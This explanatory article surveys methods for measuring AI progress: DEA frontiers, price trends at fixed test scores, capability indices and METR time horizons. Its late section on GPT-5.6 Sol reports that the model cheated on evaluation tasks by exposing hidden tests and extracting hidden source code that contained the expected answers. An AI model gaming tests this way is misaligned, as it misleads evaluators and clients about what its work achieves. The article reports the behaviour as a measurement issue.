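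Lim and colleagues found such ties for five of the fighters and nine of the airliners. The Boeing 747-100's effective date could be 1984.8, which gives a yearly gain of 0.06%, or 2001.6, which gives 0.03%. Different software packages returned different solutions, so researchers could get different forecasts from the same data. Lim and colleagues recommend an explicit rule, such as always taking the earliest or the latest effective date. Taking the earliest date gave better forecasts for both kinds of aircraft, but they considered two cases too few for general advice.

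### Too few rates

A reasonably sized dataset can yield very few rates. Of the 24 airliners released up to 2007, seven were already behind the frontier at release and six were still on it in 2007. Excluding the 777-200ER as well leaves ten rates. Only six of the 12 early fighters had rates, and their mean is 1.069, which is a yearly gain of 6.9% and a doubling time of about ten years. Removing the F-94 alone cuts the yearly gain to 5.8%.

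Excluding products that never leave the frontier makes progress look faster, because the average then includes only the places where the frontier moved. Counting them as cases of no progress, with a rate of 1, would lower the fighters' mean from 1.069 to 1.035. But a rate of 1 is too low for a recent product such as the F-5A, which first flew in 1959 and had hardly any time to become obsolete by 1960. It is best to treat the two means as a rough range, here 3.5% to 6.9% a year.

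Display panels are an extreme example. Lim and Anderson (2016), in *Technology Trajectory Mapping Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, compared several hundred panels on eight dimensions, including resolution, brightness and energy use. ViewSonic's VP140, from 1998, had an expansion factor of 1.78 against the 2012 frontier, which is 4.2% a year over 14 years. Samsung's 570DX, a 57-inch outdoor display from 2007, was still on the frontier in 2012, so TFDEA gives no rate for it. No blend of other panels offered more than 66% of its performance on every dimension. The frontier near the 570DX may have stopped moving, or manufacturers may have lost interest in that kind of display.

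Adding dimensions makes the shortage worse, since more old products then stay on the frontier. The choice of characteristics also affects the rates themselves, as two fighter studies suggest. Using four characteristics, Martino gets a factor of 1.68 for the F-80 by 1960. Lee and Lee list only 1.30, with an effective date in the late 1970s. Since a later frontier can't lower the factor if the data stay the same, the difference must come from the aircraft characteristics. Lee and Lee's average for US fighters is 1.0052, or about half a per cent a year. Some of their individual rates don't follow from the factors and dates listed beside them, so the exact average deserves little weight.

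The final date of the analysis also affects which products have rates. If the example ends in year 1, C has not yet left the frontier, so it has no rate. A's rate is 1.50, B's is 1.59 and the mean is 1.54. If the example ends a year later, the average includes C's low rate, B's rate is lower, and the mean drops to 1.34. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation for several final dates and report how many products contribute to each result.

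### Applying the procedure to AI models

It is unclear whether anyone has published a TFDEA of frontier AI models. Lim and colleagues mostly list applications to physical products, such as microprocessors, flat panels, battle tanks and electric vehicles. Shin's work on graphics processors is the closest to AI. Zhou and colleagues applied DEA to small language models but did not report a rate of improvement.

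AI models suit this method better than aircraft in one respect, because developers replace them quickly and more of them leave the frontier. But the intervals between models are also short, which exaggerates small differences when they are converted to yearly rates. Suppose a new model offers 10% more on every dimension than one announced 11 weeks earlier, a difference that a single lucky score could produce. The rate is 1.1^(52/11), or 1.57 a year. If the analyst instead uses the date the older model became available to buyers, four weeks after its announcement, the interval is only seven weeks and the rate is 2.03.

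The ordinary mean gives such a rate the same weight as one measured over two years. An alternative is to add up the logarithms of all the expansion factors and divide by the total elapsed time:

pooled rate = exp((ln φ₁ + ln φ₂ + …) / (T₁ + T₂ + …))

where T is the number of years between each model's release and the date of its comparison point. This gives longer intervals more weight. For the invented models the pooled rate is 1.30, and for the six fighters it is 1.058 instead of 1.069. If B had come out in year 0.3 and the analysis stopped in year 1, the ordinary mean of A's and B's rates would be about 52, while the pooled rate would be 1.72. Pooling doesn't remove the error in a lucky score, so it still helps to set a minimum interval, such as six months.

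The unit of time needs checking too. In a smartphone example, Lee and Lee's software reports an "annual" rate of 1.021, but their data apparently number the release dates in quarters. If so, 1.021 is the quarterly rate, and the yearly rate is 1.087. The same mistake with monthly data on AI models would make a doubling every eight months look like growth of 9% a year.

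## Including price as a dimension

Adding price to a frontier gives an analyst several rates to choose from. The price of a given quality falls, the quality available at a given price rises, and the best quality at any price rises, each at its own speed. For the five invented models, the frontiers of year 0 and year 2 give these results:

| What the buyer wants | Year 0 | Year 2 | Yearly change |
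|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model for 6-hour tasks | C, $1.00 per standard task | E, 17 cents | Price divided by 2.45 |
| Cheapest model for 4-hour tasks | B, 25 cents | E, 17 cents | Price divided by 1.22 |
| Longest tasks for at most 25 cents | B, 4 hours | E, 8 hours | Length multiplied by 1.41 |
| Longest tasks at any price | C, 6 hours | E, 8 hours | Length multiplied by 1.15 |

The rates differ although they all come from the same five models. The price of 6-hour tasks fell fastest because C was the only model that could do them in year 0, and it was expensive.

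Each rate also depends on a quantity that can't be measured for some models. METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI models, defines expenditure at a fixed score as the least a model must spend to reach that score. This has no finite value for a model that can't reach the score, so a price series for a difficult test can start only when some model first passes it. Evaluators who report the best score usually let models spend until more spending stops helping. That score isn't well defined for a model that keeps improving as it spends more.

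### The price of a given test score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) estimated all three rates for real models. It used token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, collected from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website, and took the cheapest provider of each model. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and providers charge per million tokens. Multiplying these prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's test runs gave the cost of running the full test. Each change in a model's price added a new data point. GPQA Diamond had 138 data points from 93 models, but SWE-bench Verified had only 21 from 19.

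For each test they fitted the equation

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × time in years

The coefficient β₂ shows how the cost changes while the score stays the same. With logarithms to base 10, the cost of a given score falls by a factor of 10^(−β₂) a year. The main analysis left out every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. The yearly factors, with 90% intervals, were:

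| Test | Fall in cost, undominated models | Fall in cost, all models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the middle column as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The evidence for software engineering is weak because the interval includes factors below 1, which would mean that prices rose. A single rate per test also hides large differences between levels of quality. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of achieving a score in the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest band.

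### The quality available at a given price

To estimate the second rate, Gundlach and colleagues turned the equation round and predicted the log-odds of the score from time, with and without the cost of the run. Their coefficients for the undominated models convert to these factors:

| Test | Yearly growth in odds, ignoring cost | Yearly growth in odds at fixed cost | Gain in odds from spending ten times as much |
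|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 13.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The last column assumes base-10 logarithms, which make the two sets of coefficients agree. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed roughly halves the yearly gain in log-odds, from 1.30 to 0.68. Models under a fixed budget had stopped improving on this test, but on the other two tests they improved about as fast as models with no budget limit. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding benefited more from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and doesn't directly make it more expensive to run.

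The second equation also implies that the price of a fixed score falls over time, and much faster than under the first equation. On GPQA Diamond, a year adds 0.68 to the log-odds and a tenfold increase in spending adds 0.57. After a year, a buyer can therefore get the same score for about 16 times less (10^(0.68/0.57)), compared with 5.3 times less under the first equation. The same calculation gives a factor of about 29 for OTIS Mock AIME and 17 for SWE-bench Verified.

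The two answers differ because a regression treats all the scatter as error in the variable it predicts, which is cost in the first equation and score in the second. If both are noisy, as seems likely, the true rate lies between the two answers, and "5 to 10 times a year" is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle. A frontier calculation doesn't require choosing one variable to predict, but it is more sensitive to a single lucky score.

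### Why record scores became more expensive

Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the test. This is compatible with falling prices because the best-scoring model keeps changing. The cost of a record grows each year by

(today's cost of the new record score / today's cost of the old record score) / yearly fall in the price of a fixed score

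Suppose last year's record score now costs a fifth of what it did, and this year's record model costs 15 times as much to run as the cheapest model that matches the old record. This year's record model then costs 15/5, or three, times as much to run as last year's did. Buyers therefore pay 80% less for last year's quality but 200% more for the best available.

The calculation does not require the cost per task of record-setting models to rise, and among the invented models it fell from $1.00 to 17 cents. The increase among real models is also based on only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other tests, so one developer's decision to let a model reason for longer can change the rate considerably.

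Higher spending can pay for larger tasks as well as for more reasoning on each one. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calculated the ratio of what models cost to run on a task to what a person would cost. Among tasks that the models completed, this ratio did not rise with the length of the task. Even at the task length that models complete 80% of the time, it stayed well below 1. So rising costs on long tasks may reflect the larger amount of work that models now do. This doesn't explain the higher costs on GPQA Diamond, where the questions stayed the same and record-setting models cost more to run on each one.

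### Token prices

Many estimates use the price per token, which is easier to find than the cost of a completed test. Epoch AI tracked the price per token for equivalent performance from April 2023 to March 2025 and found that it fell by more than a factor of ten. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's yearly rates of decline range from a factor of nine to a factor of 900, depending on the test score a model has to reach. The highest rates may partly reflect short measurement periods, which can inflate yearly rates as they do in TFDEA.

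Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower because they counted the extra tokens that newer models use, their data begin a year later, and they had nearly ten times as many models per test. Counting the extra tokens matters most when comparing reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, because providers charge for all of that text.

More recent models can also need fewer tokens for the same result. In another analysis, Epoch AI reports that o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. The total cost fell by a factor of about three, so each token from the newer model was roughly three times as expensive, and an index of token prices alone would show a rise. The cost fell at a rate of about 5.2 times a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year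 across tasks.

Du, whose preprint on model prices also includes a frontier analysis, grouped models by price and fitted a price trend to each group. Prices halved every 1.10 years among models below $0.50 per million input tokens and every 1.55 years in the middle group. The most expensive models showed almost no trend. But grouping by price biases these trends. When an equally good $4 model replaces a $6 one, the new model belongs to the middle group, so the price drop doesn't appear in the top group's trend.

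Zhu grouped models by capability instead, using a scale estimated from 4,605 test scores, and joined it to 21,024 posted prices. The central equation is

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + an effect for each month

and the month effects trace the price at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 this price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Following the price of each existing model gives a fall of only 7% a year, because providers seldom change the price of a model once it is on sale. Most of the improvement arrives when a better model appears at a similar price, as happened in February and September 2025. Those two months account for half of the total fall. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall at all in its central estimate.

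A fall of 40% a year is a factor of 1.7, far below 5 or 10. This is partly because the index describes the whole range of models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would never choose, while a frontier follows the cheapest. But in Zhu's data, even the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year, or 2.3 for a higher level. The periods also differ, and Zhu's prices are per token, so they ignore changes in how many tokens a task takes. The estimate also depends on the capability scale. The yearly factor ranges from 1.4 to 2.4 across three ways of treating errors in the scale and two sets of tests.

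### Prices per task

Multiplying the price per token by the tokens used for a set of tasks should come closer to what a buyer cares about. The first version of *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), released in August, reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens. Zhu withdrew this result in a revised version, after finding that the direction of the trend depended on how many months each regression covered:

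| Method | Start of the series | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months in one regression | April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Moving 7-month window | September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| Moving 13-month window | March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

All three series end in July 2026, and all three intervals include zero. A longer window leaves fewer months to report, so the series also cover different periods. The data can't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell, mainly because Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month.

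Zhu also cites a 2026 Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought*, which estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The report uses the lowest price at which any combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget reaches that level. Zhu's figures are not enough to confirm or refute this estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

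### The price of a correct answer

A cheap model that usually fails may cost more in the end than an expensive one that usually succeeds. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, adapted Farrell's theory of efficient production to account for this. If one attempt at a problem costs C and succeeds with probability R, then

cost-of-pass = C / R

because a model needs 1/R independent attempts on average to get one success. A model that charges 2 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of 8 cents. One that charges 5 cents and succeeds 80% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 6.25 cents, which makes it the better choice. Like the perfect judge in Fowler and colleagues' estimates, the formula assumes that the buyer can recognize a correct answer at no cost.

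For each problem in a test, Erol and colleagues took the cost of the cheapest option among the available models and a human expert, then averaged these costs over the test. They studied ten models and tracked the average from May 2024 to February 2025. It halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on the 2024 AIME competition, equivalent to falling by factors of about 24 and 3.2 per year.

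But the curve they fitted has the form

a × e^(−bt) + c

and the halving times apply only to the first part. The cost never falls below c, so a forecaster who halves the whole cost every 2.6 months will predict prices that are too low.

The human expert also strongly affects the average. Imagine an expert who charges $15 per problem and a model that solves 80% of the problems for 10 cents each. The average is $3.08, nearly all of it paid to the expert for the problems the model can't solve. If a new model solves 90% at the same price, the average drops to $1.59. The cost-of-pass has almost halved although the model's price hasn't changed. Something similar probably happened on AIME, where the average was $14.01 with GPT-4o and the expert, and $2.03 with o3-mini and the expert. Reasoning models have more expensive tokens, but removing them all would have made the final AIME average about five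 times as high.

So the measure reflects rising capability as well as falling prices. It can help someone decide whether to hire a person or use a model, but it shouldn't be treated as a price trend at fixed quality.

### The Malmquist index

The frontier can move outward while most models fall further behind it. The *Malmquist index* separates the two movements by following the same developer or product line between two dates. It uses four expansion factors. Write φ(m, f) for the factor of the model from date m measured against the frontier of date f, with 0 for the earlier date and 1 for the later. Then

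catch-up = φ(0,0) / φ(1,1)

frontier shift = √( φ(0,1)/φ(0,0) × φ(1,1)/φ(1,0) )

Malmquist index = catch-up × frontier shift

Catch-up is above 1 if the developer has moved closer to the frontier. The frontier shift is the geometric mean of how much further away the frontier has become for the old model and for the new one.

Suppose the best model on the market offers 100 quality points per dollar at the first date and 300 at the second, while one developer goes from 50 to 120. Under constant returns to scale, the four factors are:

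| Developer's model | Against the earlier frontier | Against the later frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, 50 points per dollar | 2 | 6 |
| Later, 120 points per dollar | 0.83 | 2.5 |

The factor of 0.83 is below 1 because the later model is better than anything available at the first date. Catch-up is 2/2.5, or 0.8, so the developer fell further behind the frontier. The frontier shift is √(3 × 3), or 3. The product of catch-up and frontier shift is 2.4, which is the developer's own improvement from 50 to 120.

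Du applied the index to model prices in the March 2026 preprint, with price as the only input and a quality score from 0 to 100 as the only output. The last column below converts the frontier shift to a yearly rate, which matters for the middle period because it lasted only three quarters:

| Period | Catch-up | Frontier shift | Malmquist index | Frontier shift per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q1 2024 | 0.73 | 2.91 | 2.13 | 2.9 |
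| Q1 2024 to Q4 2024 | 0.99 | 4.13 | 4.11 | 6.6 |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.0 |

The frontier shift was the dominant driver of improvement in the first two periods. In the last period the frontier did not move and the whole 3.5% improvement came from catch-up, which contradicts Du's conclusion that the frontier shift was dominant "across all periods".

The frontier's lack of movement in 2025 is weak evidence about AI models in general, because under constant returns the best ratio of quality to price determines the whole frontier. In March 2026, only two of Du's 318 models were on it, both from the company Liquid and both priced at one cent per million tokens. Quality scores ranged only from 35 to 95, a factor of 2.7, while input prices ranged from one cent to $150, a factor of 15,000. Even a model with the top score of 95 would have had to cost less than three cents to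 match the two Liquid models. Du's average efficiency of 0.087 mainly shows that most models cost far more than the cheapest ones.

Constant returns is rarely a good assumption for measures of ability, although repeated attempts can sometimes make up for a lower score on problems with checkable answers. Du's summary figures show that the assumption doesn't fit. Du reports that from early 2023 to late 2025, cost at equivalent quality fell 99.3%, a factor of about 143, and performance at equivalent price rose 46.7%, a factor of 1.47. Under constant returns, these two factors would be equal, and both would match the total frontier shift, a factor of about 12. The quality score is also Du's own composite, so doubling it has no clear meaning.

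Du tested the efficiency scores by changing the quality scores by 20% and found the same ranking of models. This is weak evidence of reliability because prices vary much more than quality. Switching to variable returns changed the ranking noticeably, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the original. An analyst using the Malmquist index for AI models should at least repeat it with variable returns or FDH, and calculate the frontier shift separately for weak and strong models.

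### Price, cost and competition

A provider can lower its price without better technology by accepting a smaller profit. If running a model costs $1 and the provider keeps 80% of the price as margin, the price is $5. Cutting the margin to 20% lowers the price to $1.25, a fourfold fall. Price falls from shrinking margins can't go on for long, unlike those from better chips or software, so a forecaster needs to know what caused a fall.

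Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate them using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Among undominated open models, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on OTIS Mock AIME. Chip prices for the same performance fell by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by 1.43 leaves yearly factors of about 3.2 and 3.3, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense that includes training data and model design.

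Dividing the rate for all undominated models by the rate for open ones gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition, 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on OTIS Mock AIME. The intervals for the two rates overlap heavily, so the data are also consistent with no effect. The estimate for algorithms depends heavily on which models are included. Using all open models, instead of only the undominated ones, lowers the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond from 4.6 to 1.2, and adjusting for chips then leaves nothing to attribute to algorithms. Companies that host open models may also have cut their margins during the period, which would make technical progress look faster than it was.

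Du reaches a stronger conclusion about competition from less evidence. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 launched in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du takes this as proof that o1's high price reflected market power, but R1 was a different model and may have been much cheaper to run. Du estimates that DeepSeek's design, which uses only part of the network for each token, cuts the computation per token 18-fold, compared with a 27-fold gap in price.

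Du also concludes that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the driver of falling prices, based on a test for a break in the price trend. The test can show that the trend changed, but not why. Du tried many dates and chose the one with the strongest result, so the reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the evidence for a break.

All of these studies use posted prices, which can change differently from what customers pay. Providers give discounts for large contracts, for work that can wait and for text the model has recently processed. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that the average price American businesses paid fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. In Zhu's data, posted prices of existing models hardly changed between January and July.

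One explanation is that businesses switched to cheaper models. The share of usage going to the most capable models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. If those models cost $2 per million tokens and all others cost 20 cents, this shift would reduce the average price by 12% even if no provider changed its prices. In that case, customers pay less because they buy less capable models, and the frontier hasn't moved.

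## Combining many tests into one capability index

A frontier gives a different rate for each mix of qualities, and missing scores or one lucky result can change any of these rates. The main alternative is to estimate a single capability score for each model from all its available test results. The analyst then fits a line to the scores of models that set a record when they were released, and the slope is the rate of improvement.

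### A curve for every test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests on one scale with the equation

score of model m on test b = σ(αᵦ × (Cₘ − Dᵦ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- Cₘ is the capability of model m.
- Dᵦ is the difficulty of test b. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- αᵦ is the slope of test b, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

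The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. The equation is simpler in log-odds:

log-odds of the score = αᵦ × (Cₘ − Dᵦ)

As capability increases, the log-odds therefore rise faster on tests with a steeper slope.

The slope depends on how much a test's questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares two ways of writing a test of 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models well near that level and hardly at all elsewhere. If they range from easy to very hard, the test covers more models, but the results are noisier because there are few questions at each level.

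The method resembles item response theory, which uses people's answers to individual questions to separate their ability from the difficulty of the questions. Ho and colleagues instead used each model's average score on a whole test, because question-level results are often unavailable. One drawback is that a test's weight depends on how its developers grouped the questions. Splitting a test into two similar halves and entering both would roughly double its weight, although the questions are the same.

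The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, less than a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three tests or fewer. The fit uses only the scores that exist, so they did not need to fill the remaining gaps with averages.

### Linking models that never took the same test

Four invented models and two invented tests show how the method works with missing scores:

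| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| J | 50% | – |
| K | 73% | 12% |
| L | 88% | 50% |
| M | – | 88% |

J and M have no test in common. K and L took both tests, so they can link the two.

The scale needs a zero and a unit first. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. The analyst can therefore give the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Ho and colleagues did this with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning from 2019. The rest follows in three steps:

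1. On the easy test, capability now equals the log-odds of the score. This gives 0 for J, 1 for K and 2 for L.
2. On the hard test, K's log-odds are −2 and L's are 0. One extra unit of capability adds 2 to the log-odds, so the slope is 2. L scores 50%, so the difficulty equals L's capability, which is 2.
3. M's log-odds on the hard test are 2. Solving 2 = 2 × (C − 2) gives M a capability of 3.

M is therefore three units ahead of J. The equation also predicts the missing scores, about 95% for M on the easy test and 2% for J on the hard one.

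With only two linking models, the result is fragile. If L had scored 85% on the easy test instead of 88%, its capability would be 1.7, the hard test's slope would be 2.7 and M's capability would drop by half a unit to 2.5, even though M never took the easy test. Real data have many more links. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that minimized the squared errors in the scores plus a small penalty for large values.

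The links are weakest for the newest and hardest tests. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, so a wide range of capabilities gives nearly the same score. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these tests.

### The rate among record holders

For models released from 2023 onwards that set a new record, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.55 units a year. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. They repeated the calculation with other choices of data:

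| Data | Units per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| 100 random selections of the tests | 0.54 (median) | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| Models from before 2023 included | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.46 |

The rate is fairly stable when some tests are missing, but it depends on the starting date. Including the older models adds only about 100 scores but lowers the rate by nearly a quarter.

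Developers might also have trained their models for particular tests. To check, Ho and colleagues compared tests on which major developers had published results with tests on which they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is less than three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant.

Epoch AI applies the same method to continuously updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 tests in June 2026. It rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. With data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The line runs through 13 successive record holders, including these:

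| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 | 137.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 162.0 |

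The intervals for the last two models overlap almost completely, so it is uncertain which is more capable. This has little effect on the rate, because the two differ by less than one point, while the whole series rises by about 25. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the data ended, scored 166 points, close to the 165.3 that the line gives for early September. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives a rate of 14 points a year.

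The two published rates are also close to each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the scale of Ho and colleagues and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit corresponds to about 24 points. The rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 points a year. The conversion is rough because the two scales come from separate fits.

### Why points are not percentages

The ECI and the scale of Ho and colleagues, like Arena's ratings, have an arbitrary zero, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless. For example, GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI but 46% higher on the scale of Ho and colleagues. Likewise, a gain of 14 points a year is not 9% annual growth for a model scoring 150.

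Nor does a point correspond to a fixed gain in test scores. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI listed GPT-5 mini at 142 points, with scores of 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath. A more capable model would gain on both tests, but by different amounts. Under the equation, a rise of ΔC units multiplies the odds of success on a test by

e^(α × ΔC)

where α is the test's slope. A year's progress of 0.55 units multiplies the odds by 1.7 on a test with a slope of 1, and by 9 on a test with a slope of 4.

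Differences between models' scores can still be compared. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Yearly rates can also be compared, so progress of 14 points a year is 2.3 times as fast as progress of 6 points a year.

To attach a more familiar meaning to the scale, Ho and colleagues related capability to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their equation is

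time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, the equation gives a time horizon of 181 minutes, between the 138 and 214 minutes that METR measured with two sets of tasks. When Ho and colleagues tested the equation on models they had not used to fit it, it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A rise of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, a doubling about every four months, although their main text gives about five months.

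Epoch AI observed a similar relation when it launched the ECI, with 5 points corresponding to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would also double the horizon about every four months. The relation may have changed as models improved, and it gives no information about abilities that METR's tasks don't cover.

### Task length as a scale

METR's time horizon is also a single number for each model, but it has a natural unit because it measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. The two hours in a 2-hour horizon are the person's working time, and the model usually finishes much faster.

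The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equation for the probability that a model completes a task:

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. This is the same curve as before, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But the slope now varies by model instead of by test, and the difficulty comes from human working times instead of the models' own scores, which is why the result is in hours.

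Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 1. The odds of success are then h/t, so the model completes 80% of 1-hour tasks, 50% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The general formula for the 80% time horizon is

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a slope of 0.5, the same model would complete 80% of tasks only up to 15 minutes long.

METR runs each model several times on every task and chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR estimates the uncertainty by randomly resampling the families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve.

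A straight line through the logarithms of the record horizons then gives a doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the results from its original tasks with those from an enlarged set:

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Yearly growth factor, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 |
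| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines their old results with newer ones. The doubling time depends on the starting date, and the choice of date changes the yearly growth factor almost fivefold. The new tasks also made the trend since 2023 steeper, because they lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks these tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the change in the rate comes from a change in what the test measures.

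In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to about a fifth. Dror Poleg lists doubling times from a later results file with 26 models. They are about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, close to the January figures.

The time horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, but using only METR's private tasks lowers it to about 7 hours. Giving the model a perfect record on every task shorter than 15 minutes also lowers it, to 9 hours. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

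In a post on the method's limitations, one of its main developers at METR (2026) argues that the long-run trend deserves more trust than any one model's horizon. If people really needed half as long as METR estimates for every task, all horizons would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. But this argument fails if the errors are proportionally larger for long tasks. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 to 8 hours in a year, a doubling every four months. If the 8-hour tasks really take 4 hours, the doubling time is six months. This is a concern because METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and estimates the rest.

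The time horizon also applies only to a limited range of work. On visual computer use, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other fields, so the growth rate may carry over to other work better than the horizon lengths do. In a frontier, the time horizon is best treated as one dimension, such as software task length.

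### How cheating changed one model's value

The single number can depend heavily on a scoring rule. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. In some submissions it included code that exposed hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

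| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

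Counting cheating as success would drastically change a short-term rate. Under the standard rule, Sol's time horizon is slightly shorter than that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. If cheating counts as success, the time horizon doubled about every five weeks between the two models.

The standard rule is the sensible one for measuring useful work, since a program that only tricks the tests is useless to a client who wants working software. But the rule may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly.

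Other tests help narrow the range. METR judged, partly from scores that OpenAI shared, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. On the ECI, Sol has 161.1 points and Opus 4.6 has 155.0. If time horizon doubles every 5 points, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would imply about 28 hours for Sol. This estimate is rough, but it makes a time horizon of 270 hours look implausible.

### Index or frontier

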